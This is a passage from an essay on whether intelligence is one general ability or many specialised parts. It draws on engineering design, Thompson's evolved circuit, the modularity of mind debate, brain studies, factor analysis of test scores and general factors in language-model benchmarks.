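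With γ = 1 and components that don't affect one another, d is 1, and doubling the number of attempts eventually halves the cost. If each change affects five components, doubling the attempts reduces the cost by only about 13 per cent. Cutting the cost to a tenth of its present level takes about ten times as many attempts as the inventor has already made in the first case, and about 100,000 times as many in the second.

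The number of components doesn't appear in the exponent, so in this model a technology with 10,000 independent parts eventually improves at the same percentage rate as one with ten, although it takes longer to reach that rate. But one component that is tied to several others can slow the whole technology. Suppose every part of an electric car can change alone except the battery, which can change only together with three other parts. In the long run the battery dominates the cost, and the whole car improves as slowly as if d were 4 for every part. The cost also falls erratically, barely changing for long periods and then dropping sharply when someone finds a better battery.

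McNerney and colleagues point out that the costs of real technologies are commonly reported to fall by 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, which fits the formula if γd is about 3. This is weak support, because nobody has a good independent way to measure γ, and the number of units produced is only a stand-in for the number of attempts. They proposed a better test, comparing the cost histories of different technologies with their design structure matrices, which are tables where engineers record which components a change to each component would affect. One such table for a car's brake system has 13 components, so even a system that a mechanic can replace without touching the engine has plenty of internal links. The value of d also depends on how finely the engineers divide the technology, so a table that treats the electrical system as one part will give a different d from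 one that lists every wire.

The inventors in this model know nothing and learn nothing, and McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* criticises this model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Real engineers also change the links between parts. If someone designs a standard mounting for the battery, later batteries can change without changes to the other three parts, and d falls from 4 to 1. Whoever designs the mounting has to know something about all four parts, so even when specialists can improve an artefact's parts separately, that may be because someone understood how they fit together.

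### Why the best parts don't make the best car

Critics are right that a car contains no single quantity that measures how good it is. Fifty kilograms of extra steel in the doors makes a car safer, but also slower and more expensive. A racing driver will probably refuse the steel, while parents of small children may want it. A design is Pareto-efficient if you can't make it better in one respect without making it worse in another. There are usually many such designs, and engineering alone can't determine which to build. You also need to know how much speed the buyer would give up for a certain amount of safety. Yudkowsky's measure requires this preference ordering as an input.

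Cars can still get better overall. A modern family car is faster, safer and more reliable than one from 1920, and hardly any driver would rank the older car higher. The lack of a single scale is a problem only when designers have to give up one good quality for another, which isn't always necessary.

Even when everyone agrees on the goal, choosing the best version of each part can give a bad result. Suppose a team wants the car with the most power for its weight, and can choose between two engines and two frames. One engine produces 150 kilowatts and weighs 250 kilograms, and the other produces 100 kilowatts and weighs 100 kilograms. The light frame weighs 400 kilograms and the strong one 700, including everything in the car except the engine. Engine specialists would choose the more powerful engine and frame specialists the lighter frame, but the light frame can't carry that engine. The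 car has 158 kilowatts per tonne with the more powerful engine in the strong frame, and 200 with the weaker engine in the light frame.

Aircraft engineers have this problem all the time, and their answer is multidisciplinary design optimisation. The distance a jet can fly at a given speed, with given engines, is roughly proportional to

(lift ÷ drag) × ln(weight at take-off ÷ weight at landing)

Long, slender wings improve the ratio of lift to drag, but they need more material to keep them from breaking. An aircraft might take off at 100 tonnes, burn 25 tonnes of fuel and have a lift-to-drag ratio of 18. Suppose the aerodynamics department proposes a longer wing that would increase the ratio to 19. If the new wing is one tonne heavier and the aircraft carries one tonne less fuel to compensate, it can fly almost 1 per cent further. If the wing is two tonnes heavier, with two tonnes less fuel,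 the range falls by about 4 per cent. The aerodynamicists therefore need the wing's weight to tell whether it is an improvement, but the structural engineers can't work out that weight until they know the forces on the wing. The wing also bends in flight, which changes its shape and therefore the forces.

If each department finishes its own work and passes it on to the next, they can easily end up with the heavier wing. In multidisciplinary design optimisation, engineers connect the departments' computer models. One model calculates the forces on the wing, and another calculates how far the wing bends. The first then recalculates the forces for the bent wing, and this repeats until the results are consistent. A search program varies the shape of the wing and the thickness of its structure together, and keeps the combinations that improve the aircraft as a whole. The aircraft still has wings,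 engines and a fuselage, specialists still write the models, and engineers must still decide whether range, price or noise matters most.

### A circuit without separable parts

The wing and the fuel tank interact, but they are easy to tell apart. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an artefact whose parts are hard to tell apart. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used artificial evolution to design an electronic circuit that could distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one. He used a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure, and limited the circuit to a ten-by-ten square of cells. The circuit had no clock and no external timing components. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible.

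Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each specifying a configuration of the cells. His program loaded each configuration onto the real chip, played it tones for five seconds, and scored it by how much its average output differed between the two tones. High-scoring strings were more likely to become parents of the next generation, with some mixing and random mutation. None of the first 50 could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it perfectly. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 tests, and took two to three weeks.

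To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour, which left thirty-two. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. One was essential, although no other cell used the result it calculated. He suspected that these cells acted on their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects. An engineer with only the wiring diagram would have removed them as useless.

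Thompson also explained that people don't design circuits like this because doing it on paper would require solving equations for the interactions between every piece of metal and silicon. Human designers avoid this by breaking a system into parts they can understand separately, limiting how those parts affect one another, and repeating the process at higher levels. The evolutionary program worked without any understanding of the circuit, so it could use any physical effect that improved the score.

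The circuit had weaknesses that a conventional design would probably have avoided. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved, but began to fail when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the windows. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score dropped by about 7 per cent, and it took another 100 generations to get a perfect circuit there. The circuit is also very small, so its success doesn't show that the same method could produce a car.

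Still, it is a clear counterexample to the idea that every working artefact is a collection of separable parts. It also qualifies Simon's argument. Tempus's half-finished watches were worthless, but the half-evolved circuits already scored some points, and better circuits could evolve from each of them. Thompson says this was essential, and that earlier experiments with a cruder scoring method had failed. So a complex thing can develop gradually without stable subassemblies, provided the whole works a little at every stage.

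### When selection produces modules

If evolution can produce such tangles, it is puzzling that so many living things, and on many accounts their brains, are modular. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed an explanation in 2005. They evolved simulated networks and kept changing the goal, with each new goal combining the same subproblems in a different way. For example, a network might first have to report whether an image had objects on both sides, and later whether it had an object on either side. The networks developed modules for the subproblems, and adapted faster than networks that had evolved with a fixed goal. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues worked out a simple version mathematically and found the same effect.

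It's unclear how often natural environments change in this convenient way. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation that doesn't require the environment to change. Connections are a burden because an animal has to grow its nerve fibres, supply them with energy and wait for signals to travel along them. Their simulated networks had to detect whether an eight-pixel image contained an object on both its left and right halves. In some runs the program selected networks only for correct answers. In others it also favoured networks with fewer and shorter connections, although this affected selection only a quarter of the time.

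Clune and colleagues evolved networks for 25,000 generations, with and without a penalty on connections. They then measured modularity with Q, a standard score based on how many more connections fall inside modules than you'd expect by chance. Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. The penalised networks put the left and right halves of the image into separate modules in 56 per cent of runs, and the others never did. The typical penalised network also gave perfect answers, while the typical network without the penalty got 98 per cent right.

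The difference was even larger when the task changed from "both sides" to "either side". The networks that had evolved with a connection cost typically needed three generations to adapt, and the others needed 65. But Clune and colleagues also found tangled networks that did the original task perfectly. Selection for correct answers alone did not favour modular networks over tangled ones, and there seem to be many more tangled ones.

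Other simulations qualify this account but don't refute it. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also produces modules within modules, as in Hora's watches. Without that cost, this hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task itself was hierarchical. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that modularity also depends on the kind of mutation. When mutations add random numbers to connection strengths, modules appear only in special situations. All these networks are tiny compared with a brain, so the results show which pressures can produce modules but not how much each contributed in nature.

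In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the biologists Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued that their colleagues went much too far in treating organisms as collections of well-designed parts. They began with the cathedral of San Marco in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Between the arches are tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, which artists filled with mosaics. Anyone who puts a dome on rounded arches gets these spaces whether they want them or not, but the mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces for them.

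Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists divide an organism into traits and then look for the purpose of each one. When a trait turns out to be less than ideal, biologists call it a compromise that makes the whole organism as good as possible, so they credit natural selection either way. But some traits may exist only in the biologist's description. The human chin, for example, results from the interaction of two regions of growth in the jaw, and asking what the chin is for may be as misguided as asking what the spandrels are for. Gould and Lewontin also argued that *Tyrannosaurus* may well have used its tiny front legs for something, but that the legs could have shrunk simply because growth that enlarged the head and hind legs affected the front legs too.

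This objection is a problem for both sides of the dispute about intelligence. When a critic lists the parts of an organism, some of them may not be real units that could have improved separately. An admirer of optimisation may see that everything in an organism fits together, but that doesn't prove that selection favoured every feature, or that the whole is the best possible. Even modules may be by-products. Clune and colleagues were tempted to call theirs spandrels because selection had only favoured less wiring, though they noted that the modules also made the networks quicker to adapt. Biologists can still reasonably talk about parts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* gives eyes, hearts and livers as examples of modules that recur across related species with surprisingly little change.

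The critics' claim about artefacts is often roughly true, but it doesn't support the conclusion they draw from it. An aircraft has parts, but its engineers also optimise it as a whole. Clune's networks developed separate modules even though selection depended mainly on the complete network's answers.

We can also infer little about a producer's parts from the parts of its product. The same evolutionary program produced both the modular networks and the tangled ones, depending only on whether it penalised connections. Human organisations are a partial exception, since a company with separate teams for engines and seats has good reasons to keep engines and seats separate in the car. Thompson's explanation of why engineers divide systems up also suggests we can infer from a modular car that its designers couldn't work out all the interactions at once. But people would face that limit whether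 their minds relied on one general ability or on many specialised ones.

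## Whether the human mind is a collection of specialised parts

We can infer little about a mind from the parts of a car it designed, so the evidence has to come from minds and brains. Almost everyone agrees that the human mind has some specialised parts. People disagree about how many there are, whether we also reason with them, and whether they are inborn or come from experience.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor started the modern debate with *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he gave nine typical features of a module. For example, a module works quickly and automatically, deals with one kind of information, and can break down while the rest of the mind keeps working. He cared most about encapsulation, which means that a module can't use information held elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for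 example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them and believe they are equal, because your visual system can't use that belief.

Fodor thought that perception and language consist of modules like this, but that the central system, which forms beliefs and makes plans, does not. Anything you know could be relevant to what you should believe next. In principle, he said, our botany constrains our astronomy, if only we could find the connection. We also prefer beliefs that make our whole picture of the world simpler, and a system with access to only a small part of that picture can't judge whether a belief does so.

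Massive modularity is the view that the central system consists of modules too. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed it in 1994 and called it "an extremist thesis" in *In defense of massive modularity* (2001). Its other well-known defenders include the psychologist Leda Cosmides, the anthropologist John Tooby, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the philosopher Peter Carruthers. They use "module" more loosely than Fodor. Carruthers drops encapsulation in Fodor's sense and requires little more than that a module can fail separately and that the rest of the mind has no access to its inner workings. In *Moderately Massive Modularity*, he described the mind as massively, "but by no means wholly", modular.

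Some of the dispute is therefore about the meaning of "modular". Fodor and Carruthers could agree that reasoning isn't encapsulated and still disagree about whether it is modular. But most defenders of massive modularity also claim that each module handles only one domain, meaning one kind of problem or subject matter, and the disagreement over that claim is real. It would be easier to settle if psychologists said what counts as one domain, but according to *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, principled definitions are scarce.

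Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed much smaller parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described a mind as a society of agents, each too simple to be intelligent. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder activates others that start the tower, add blocks and stop when the tower is high enough. The agent that adds blocks depends on agents that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. An agent that finds things is useful for many purposes, so Minsky's parts don't each have to be specialised for a whole problem such as choosing a mate.

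On a fourth view, the brain begins as a general learner and builds most of its specialised parts from experience. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a strong version in which a newborn has learning machinery, some rewards, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, but hardly any other inborn mental programs. An adult might still have many specialised parts, so finding them in adults doesn't refute this view.

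### The argument for massive modularity

Cosmides and Tooby's argument in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) depends on three premises: different problems need different solutions, general methods face too many possibilities, and natural selection builds solutions to problems that recur.

Vervet monkeys are their example of the first premise. A vervet should climb a tree to escape a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, and stand on its hind legs and search the grass if there is a snake. It gives a different alarm call for each, since the other monkeys wouldn't know what to do if there were only one call. Success also means different things in different domains. People who avoid having sex with their relatives will usually leave more descendants, but people who avoid helping their relatives will not, so generalising from one case to the other would be a bad mistake.

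These examples show that an animal needs several goals and several responses, but not that it needs several ways of working out how to reach its goals. You can use the same map to find a restaurant or a hospital. The general-learner view also allows for different goals, because it includes inborn rewards, such as a baby's liking for certain tastes.

The second premise is about combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem gets longer. If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. A system that knows enough to ignore all but two options at each step has only about a million plans to check, which would take a thousandth of a second. Cosmides and Tooby argue that a completely general system has no such knowledge, so it can't act in time.

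They add that nobody could learn some of the necessary knowledge in a lifetime. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative only if

C < r × B

C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely related they are, which is ½ for full siblings. Suppose a woman can give her brother a benefit of 3 at a cost to herself of 2. Selection favours refusing, because 2 is more than half of 3. But it also favours a brother who presses her to help, since her cost counts only half for him, and a mother who takes his side, since she is equally related to both children. Her family will therefore teach her the wrong rule. She can't find the right one by experiment, because the results take generations to appear, but natural selection has in effect run that experiment many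 times.

If people do roughly follow Hamilton's rule, that is a good reason to think that some of our inclinations are inborn. It is a much weaker argument for massive modularity, because it rules out only a mind with only general mechanisms and no built-in knowledge. A general learner can have built-in assumptions too, as long as they are useful in many domains. The philosopher Richard Samuels points out that a few general mechanisms could also draw on a library of specialised programs. The mechanisms needn't search the whole library each time, just as you can use a public library without reading every book.

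The third premise is that selection can only build solutions to problems our ancestors met repeatedly, because it has no foresight. Chess and statistics were not among those problems, so Cosmides and Tooby think studying how people do them is a poor way to discover the mind's real parts. They compare it to studying a toaster by using it as a paperweight and a hand warmer. You would learn that it is heavy and gets hot, but not why its two heating elements are slightly further apart than the thickness of a slice of bread.

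But novelty can itself be a recurrent problem. If our ancestors kept moving into new valleys with unfamiliar plants and animals, selection could favour an ability to deal with unfamiliar things. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, accept that people have such an ability, which they call improvisational intelligence. They contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems. Their example is the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, who poison their arrows with the larvae of a local beetle, something no instinct could have prepared them to do. Cosmides and Tooby think this ability has evolved only once in four billion years, because each increase in generality multiplies the possibilities a mind has to deal with. That may explain why other animals lack the ability, but a defender of general intelligence can reply that the dispute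 is about people.

Carruthers also applies Simon's point about watches to minds, arguing that complex living things evolve in small steps and so need parts that can change separately. Critics answer that many biological parts can't change separately. An animal's two lungs depend on the same developmental processes that make its body symmetrical, and there seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without the others. Thompson's circuit also evolved without separable parts.

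### Tooby's iron law

Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to AI. The law is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others". He concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence to discover, and that intelligence won't appear just because computers have enough transistors. He said evolution built human intelligence by bundling "idiot savants", programs that are brilliant in one domain and useless elsewhere.

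As with the no-free-lunch theorem, what is true of all mathematically possible problems needn't be true of the ones people actually have. Knowing that heavy things fall unless something supports them helps with shelves, ladders and bridges, and misleads only in unusual places such as a space station. Even if the law holds for every individual program, a machine can contain many programs, and Tooby himself says that each addition can widen the range of things the whole bundle does well.

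The hard part is making the specialised programs work together. Each has to be used only where it helps, and its output has to be translated into a form that others can use. Programs can also conflict, as when Tooby was halfway up a cliff in the Sierra and his terror of falling clashed with his need to keep moving to reach safety. He hoped that AI researchers would build many specialised intelligences and connect them. Since then, developers have trained single large networks that can write code, translate between languages and solve mathematical problems. This counts against Tooby's expectation that no general procedure would get far, although specialised parts may form inside such a network as it learns.

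### Fodor against Pinker

Pinker made massive modularity popular in *How the Mind Works* (1997), and Fodor answered with *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Fodor's main objection concerned abduction, or inferring the best explanation of what you know. *Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, separates two difficulties he raised for theories of the mind as a computer. One is that the importance of a thought can depend on its whole context. Learning that there will be no wind tomorrow ruins your plan to sail to Chicago but not your plan to drive there, though the thought is the same. The other is that you have to find the relevant facts before you can use them, and checking everything you know would take far too long.

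A mind made only of modules might avoid these difficulties, since each module would use very little information. But Fodor thought such a mind was implausible for another reason, which he called the input problem. If one module detects cheating and another predicts where a thrown stone will land, something has to send a scene of two people trading food to the first module. If whatever sends it there can sort every possible scene, it isn't specialised, so the mind isn't made only of specialised parts.

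The psychologist Clark Barrett replied in 2005 that nothing needs to do the sorting. An enzyme acts only on molecules that fit it, and nothing has to deliver them to it. In the same way, perception could put its results in a shared workspace, and each module could respond to whatever matched its template. This works well if there is a simple cue, as there is for a face. A template for cheating is harder to imagine. A man who takes food and gives nothing back may be a thief, a guest or a creditor collecting a debt, and telling which requires the kind of background knowledge Fodor had in mind.

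Pinker (2005) answered in *So how does the mind work?* that Fodor had confused common sense with what scientists achieved together over millennia. Most people never connect botany with astronomy, he argued, so a theory of the ordinary mind doesn't have to explain how scientists do it. He also said that the modules he proposed were specialised in the way organs are, which doesn't require them to be encapsulated.

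Pinker is probably right that Fodor exaggerated our powers of abduction. But people still use facts from one domain in another every day, and that needs an explanation. Fodor (2006) was still pessimistic in *How the mind works*, suggesting that the history of cognitive science had consisted largely of finding more things we didn't know about cognition. Pinker's reply also makes massive modularity less useful to critics of general intelligence, because if specialised parts can freely exchange information, the mind as a whole may have very broad abilities.

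### What brains show

Brain damage provides some of the clearest evidence of specialised parts. People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, even those of their own family, but may still recognise ordinary objects. This alone doesn't show that faces have their own machinery, because faces could simply be harder to recognise than objects. Ruling that out requires a double dissociation, in which another patient has the opposite problem. Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann (1997) studied such a patient, CK, in 19 experiments. After a head injury he had great difficulty reading and recognising objects, but he recognised upright faces as well as healthy people did.

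So recognising faces depends partly on something that recognising objects doesn't. But we can't tell from either patient whether that something is inborn. A stroke can leave someone unable to read but still able to speak and understand speech. People have been writing for only about five thousand years, and most of our ancestors never learned to read, so a part of the brain specialised for reading can hardly have evolved by natural selection. Experience must have adapted older parts of the brain to reading.

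Such cases also support Fodor's view better than massive modularity, because the clearest ones involve perception and language. Cosmides and Tooby's favourite example of a reasoning module detects cheating in social exchanges. In 2002 Stone and colleagues described a patient whose brain damage had affected his reasoning about exchanges. Critics replied that such problems come with other social difficulties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is little evidence of this kind for modules in high-level thinking.

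A specialised ability doesn't need brain tissue of its own, either, because two abilities can share a region and use it differently. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain that responds strongly to faces, also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. Broca's area, which many scientists once thought was only for producing speech, also helps people recognise and imagine actions.

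Experiments on ferrets test more directly where specialisation comes from. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally receives signals from the ears. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2000 that cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In a companion experiment, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur rewired only one half of each ferret's brain. The ferrets learned, using the normal half, to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. The researchers then showed a light where only the rewired half could detect it, and the ferrets went to the spout for lights.

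*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats this as strong evidence for a general learner. It does show that what an area of cortex does depends heavily on its inputs. But the rewired ferrets saw less well than normal ones, perhaps because of damage from the surgery or because the auditory cortex was less suited to vision from the start. Vision and hearing are also fairly similar tasks, and no one has shown that the auditory cortex can take on a very different one, such as choosing mates. In untouched brains, the same areas nearly always develop in the same places, so genes must at least guide the wiring. Carruthers can accept all of this, since he doesn't insist that modules are inborn.

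There is similar evidence in people. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler and colleagues (2011) scanned the brains of two of them and found that they processed the echoes largely in cortex that sighted people use for vision. No human ancestor is known to have relied on echolocation, so this specialisation is almost certainly acquired.

The best evidence for a more general part is the multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal cortex. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) scanned people during seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, remembering locations and suppressing a misleading response. Most tasks had an easy and a hard version. The researchers analysed each person separately, because averaging different brains can make two neighbouring regions look like one. Across the tasks, the same small patches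 of cortex were more active in the hard condition. These patches often lay right next to regions that responded to only one kind of material.

This counts against the view that every part of the brain belongs to one domain. But a region that is active in every difficult task may have a narrow job, such as keeping track of which step comes next. A car's battery, for example, is involved in starting the engine, lighting the road and playing the radio, but it only supplies current. The scans also don't show how much of the network's role is inborn. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but this is similarly ambiguous, because different abilities may share some parts.

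### The case of theoretical physics

Theoretical physics is hard for massive modularity to explain. Nobody in the Pleistocene had more children because they understood electromagnetism, so selection can't have built a module for it. Yet some people are very good at physics, and their brains hardly differ from those of Pleistocene hunters.

Fodor could say that physicists use the non-modular centre of the mind, but he had no account of how it works and doubted anyone would find one soon. The view that the mind is a general learner explains physics more easily, since physics is just one more thing to learn. But it also has to explain why nearly all children learn to speak without formal lessons, most of them using complex sentences before they start school, while physics takes years of study and many people never get far. Inborn help with language would explain the difference, but so would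 the huge amount of practice children get.

Defenders of massive modularity answer that each module handles a subtask, and that modules can be combined for larger tasks. The psychologist William James thought that people are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts, and Cosmides and Tooby compare instincts to tools in a toolbox. A carpenter can make both a wardrobe and a boat with a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, without a special tool for either. Similarly, a physicist might combine abilities that evolved for judging quantities, picturing objects in space, working out causes and talking to other people.

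This is a good reply, and it explains how a mind of narrow parts could be very broad. With 30 tools, there are about 24 million ways to choose a tool for each of five steps. With 60 tools, there are 32 times as many. But most of those sequences are useless, so combining specialised parts brings back the explosion of possibilities they were supposed to prevent. The mind would also need some way of knowing which tool to use next.

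Cosmides and Tooby recognise this problem, and suspect that nobody yet has a full account of how improvisation could evolve. Part of their tentative answer is "scope syntax", a set of mechanisms that label information with the conditions under which it holds. Mushrooms may be edible here and poisonous three miles away, so it is dangerous to remember that "the mushrooms are edible" without remembering where. The same labels let people reason about things that haven't happened. You can imagine a toddler grabbing a knife from the edge of the counter and getting hurt, and move the knife without believing that the child is hurt.

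A physicist needs something like scope syntax to follow the consequences of a theory that may be false. Even if its job is narrow, scope syntax works on a very wide range of information, from facts about mushrooms and knives to facts about electrons. Carruthers suggests that language plays part of the same role, because one sentence can combine ideas from several domains. Both proposals explain the mind's breadth by adding parts that aren't confined to one domain.

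Cosmides and Tooby also expect improvisation to work with new combinations of familiar elements and to stall when the elements themselves are new. Examples from physics partly support this. Many students believe that a moving object needs a constant push, and even experts find quantum mechanics hard to picture. But physicists get past this by learning mathematics, which they can then use on further problems. Nobody is born knowing calculus, so the mind's tools can't all be inborn. People can make new ones, and others can learn to use them without reinventing them.

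Narrow parts therefore don't limit a mind to narrow abilities. Computers are an extreme example. A NAND gate is a tiny circuit with two inputs, and its output is off only when both inputs are on. With enough of these gates and enough memory, you can build a computer that runs any program. Beavers show that sophisticated parts don't guarantee broad abilities either.

How broad a mind is depends less on whether its parts are specialised than on whether they can exchange information, whether it can find the useful combinations among the many useless ones, and whether it can acquire new parts. Specialisation still affects what comes easily, which is why almost everyone can recognise a friend's face and few people can solve the equations of general relativity. It also matters for premise 4, the claim that strength in one domain carries over to others. If a machine designs superb engines because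 it is good at combining old tools and making new ones, we have reason to expect it to do well in other domains, but not if it relies on a single part specialised for engines.

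## Whether intelligence is one quantity

The best-known support for premise 3 is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that they have more of a single quantity.

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests correlate positively. People who are above average on a vocabulary test, for example, are usually above average on shape puzzles. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that these correlations are overwhelmingly positive across different sets of tests, populations and cultures. They could have been negative if, for instance, abilities competed for practice time or for room in the brain. Spearman explained the positive correlations by a single hidden variable, general intelligence, or g.

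Psychologists extract such a factor from a table of correlations. Here is an invented one for four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Shape puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Vocabulary | | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | | | 0.56 |

Suppose a person's score on each test is some multiple of their g, plus something that affects only that test. The multiple is the test's loading. In standard units, the correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, because the tests share only g. The square of the word-list test's loading is therefore the product of its correlations with vocabulary and arithmetic, divided by the correlation between those two. This is 0.30 × 0.35 ÷ 0.42 = 0.25, so the loading is 0.5. The same method gives 0.6 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.8 for shape puzzles.

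These four loadings reproduce all six correlations. If arithmetic and shape puzzles had correlated at 0.70, no four loadings would have fit the table, and a psychologist would have had to add a second factor.

Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis. It finds the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much of their variance as possible, including variance found in only one test. For these four tests, the first component accounts for about 57 per cent of the variance, compared with 25 per cent if the tests were unrelated. Krakauer gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical for people.

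### One factor without one cause

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear in test scores even if no general ability exists. Suppose a mind has a large number N of independent elements, and the strength of each element has the same variance across people. Test i draws on each element with probability pᵢ, independently of the other tests, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of the elements the test uses.

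If each element has a variance of 1, test i has a variance of about N × pᵢ, because that is how many elements it uses. Tests i and j have about N × pᵢ × pⱼ elements in common. Only these make the two scores vary together, so their covariance is also N × pᵢ × pⱼ. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

rᵢⱼ = N pᵢ pⱼ ÷ √(N pᵢ × N pⱼ) = √(pᵢ pⱼ) = √pᵢ × √pⱼ

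This is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, as if the tests had loadings of √pᵢ and √pⱼ on a single factor. If the four tests draw on elements with probabilities of 0.25, 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64, their loadings are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and every correlation in the table is unchanged. With 1,000 elements, for example, the word-list test uses about 250 and the vocabulary test about 360. They share about 90, and 90 ÷ √(250 × 360) is 0.30.

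No mechanism in Thomson's model corresponds to the general factor, g. A person's g is roughly the total quality of their elements, and shape puzzles load most heavily on it only because they use the most elements.

We can't determine from the table whether Spearman or Thomson was right, but they disagree about what would happen if someone improved part of a mind. If g is one mechanism, improving it raises all four scores. In Thomson's model, only about 28 of the 1,000 elements contribute to all four tests, so improving one element usually leaves at least one score unchanged.

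The model is crude, since real tests don't draw on parts of the mind at random. Two tests of similar things probably share more elements than they would by chance, which makes them correlate more strongly than a single factor allows. Real test scores have this extra structure. In his large survey of factor analyses (1993), John Carroll put g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and stored knowledge below it, and narrow abilities at the bottom.

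In 2006 Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated but help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at the limit it would reach alone plus a third of the other's final level. If both limits are 8, both abilities reach 12. If the second limit is raised to 16, the second ability reaches 21 and the first reaches 15, although its own limit is still 8. If the two limits are independent and vary equally across people, the final abilities correlate at 0.6. Mutualism is more favourable to premise 4 than Thomson's model is, because an improvement in one ability can spread to others even though they have no single common cause.

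Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Spearman's view. It holds that a mental test requires both specialised processes, which deal only with words or only with shapes, and general ones, such as keeping information in mind and ignoring distractions. A weak general process can lower a person's score however good the specialised ones are. Someone may know every word in a long question and still fail because she has forgotten the beginning by the time she reaches the end, and the same weakness will make her worse at mental arithmetic. The multiple-demand network in the brain is an obvious place to look for these general processes. But there are several such processes, and different tests need different combinations of them, so g is still a summary and not a single ability.

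There is a serious case that g reflects a real common cause. Krakauer reports that g factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, that g predicts education, health and job performance, and that researchers have found something like it in mice. Proposed causes include the brain's processing speed and the efficiency of a network linking its frontal and parietal regions.

This evidence shows that g isn't an accident of one set of tests, but it is less useful against Thomson's model. If each of 20 tests in that model draws on half of the elements, the total score on them correlates at about 0.95 with the total on another 20 such tests. Jobs and exams presumably draw on many of the same elements too. A common cause might also not be an ability. Severe malnutrition in childhood, for example, could lower every score.

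Krakauer separates psychometric g, a statistical regularity, from psychological g, which would be something in the mind that causes that regularity. Psychometric g is like a stock market index, which rises when most share prices do but doesn't cause them to rise.

Correlations among test scores also come only from differences between people. If every human brain contained an identical general-purpose reasoning system, it would contribute nothing to g, just as having four wheels contributes nothing to the differences between cars. Differences in health or schooling might also produce g without any such system. Yudkowsky's argument concerns something that people share and beavers lack, so these correlations neither support nor refute it.

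### General factors in AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, using benchmarks (standard sets of problems) in place of mental tests. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. The 28 correlations he could calculate, among eight of the benchmarks, were all positive and averaged 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. For these models, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than is usual for people.

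Krakauer claims that the general factor has risen and fallen. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The second figure comes from only four models, which can differ from their average in at most three independent ways. The first component would therefore explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Krakauer says there is too little data to confirm a second factor.

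On the five core benchmarks he found a smaller fall, from 92 per cent in that first year to 77 per cent in the following six months, with seven models in each group. The benchmarks may explain some of this. Once most models score above 90 per cent on a benchmark, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, and its correlations with other benchmarks fall.

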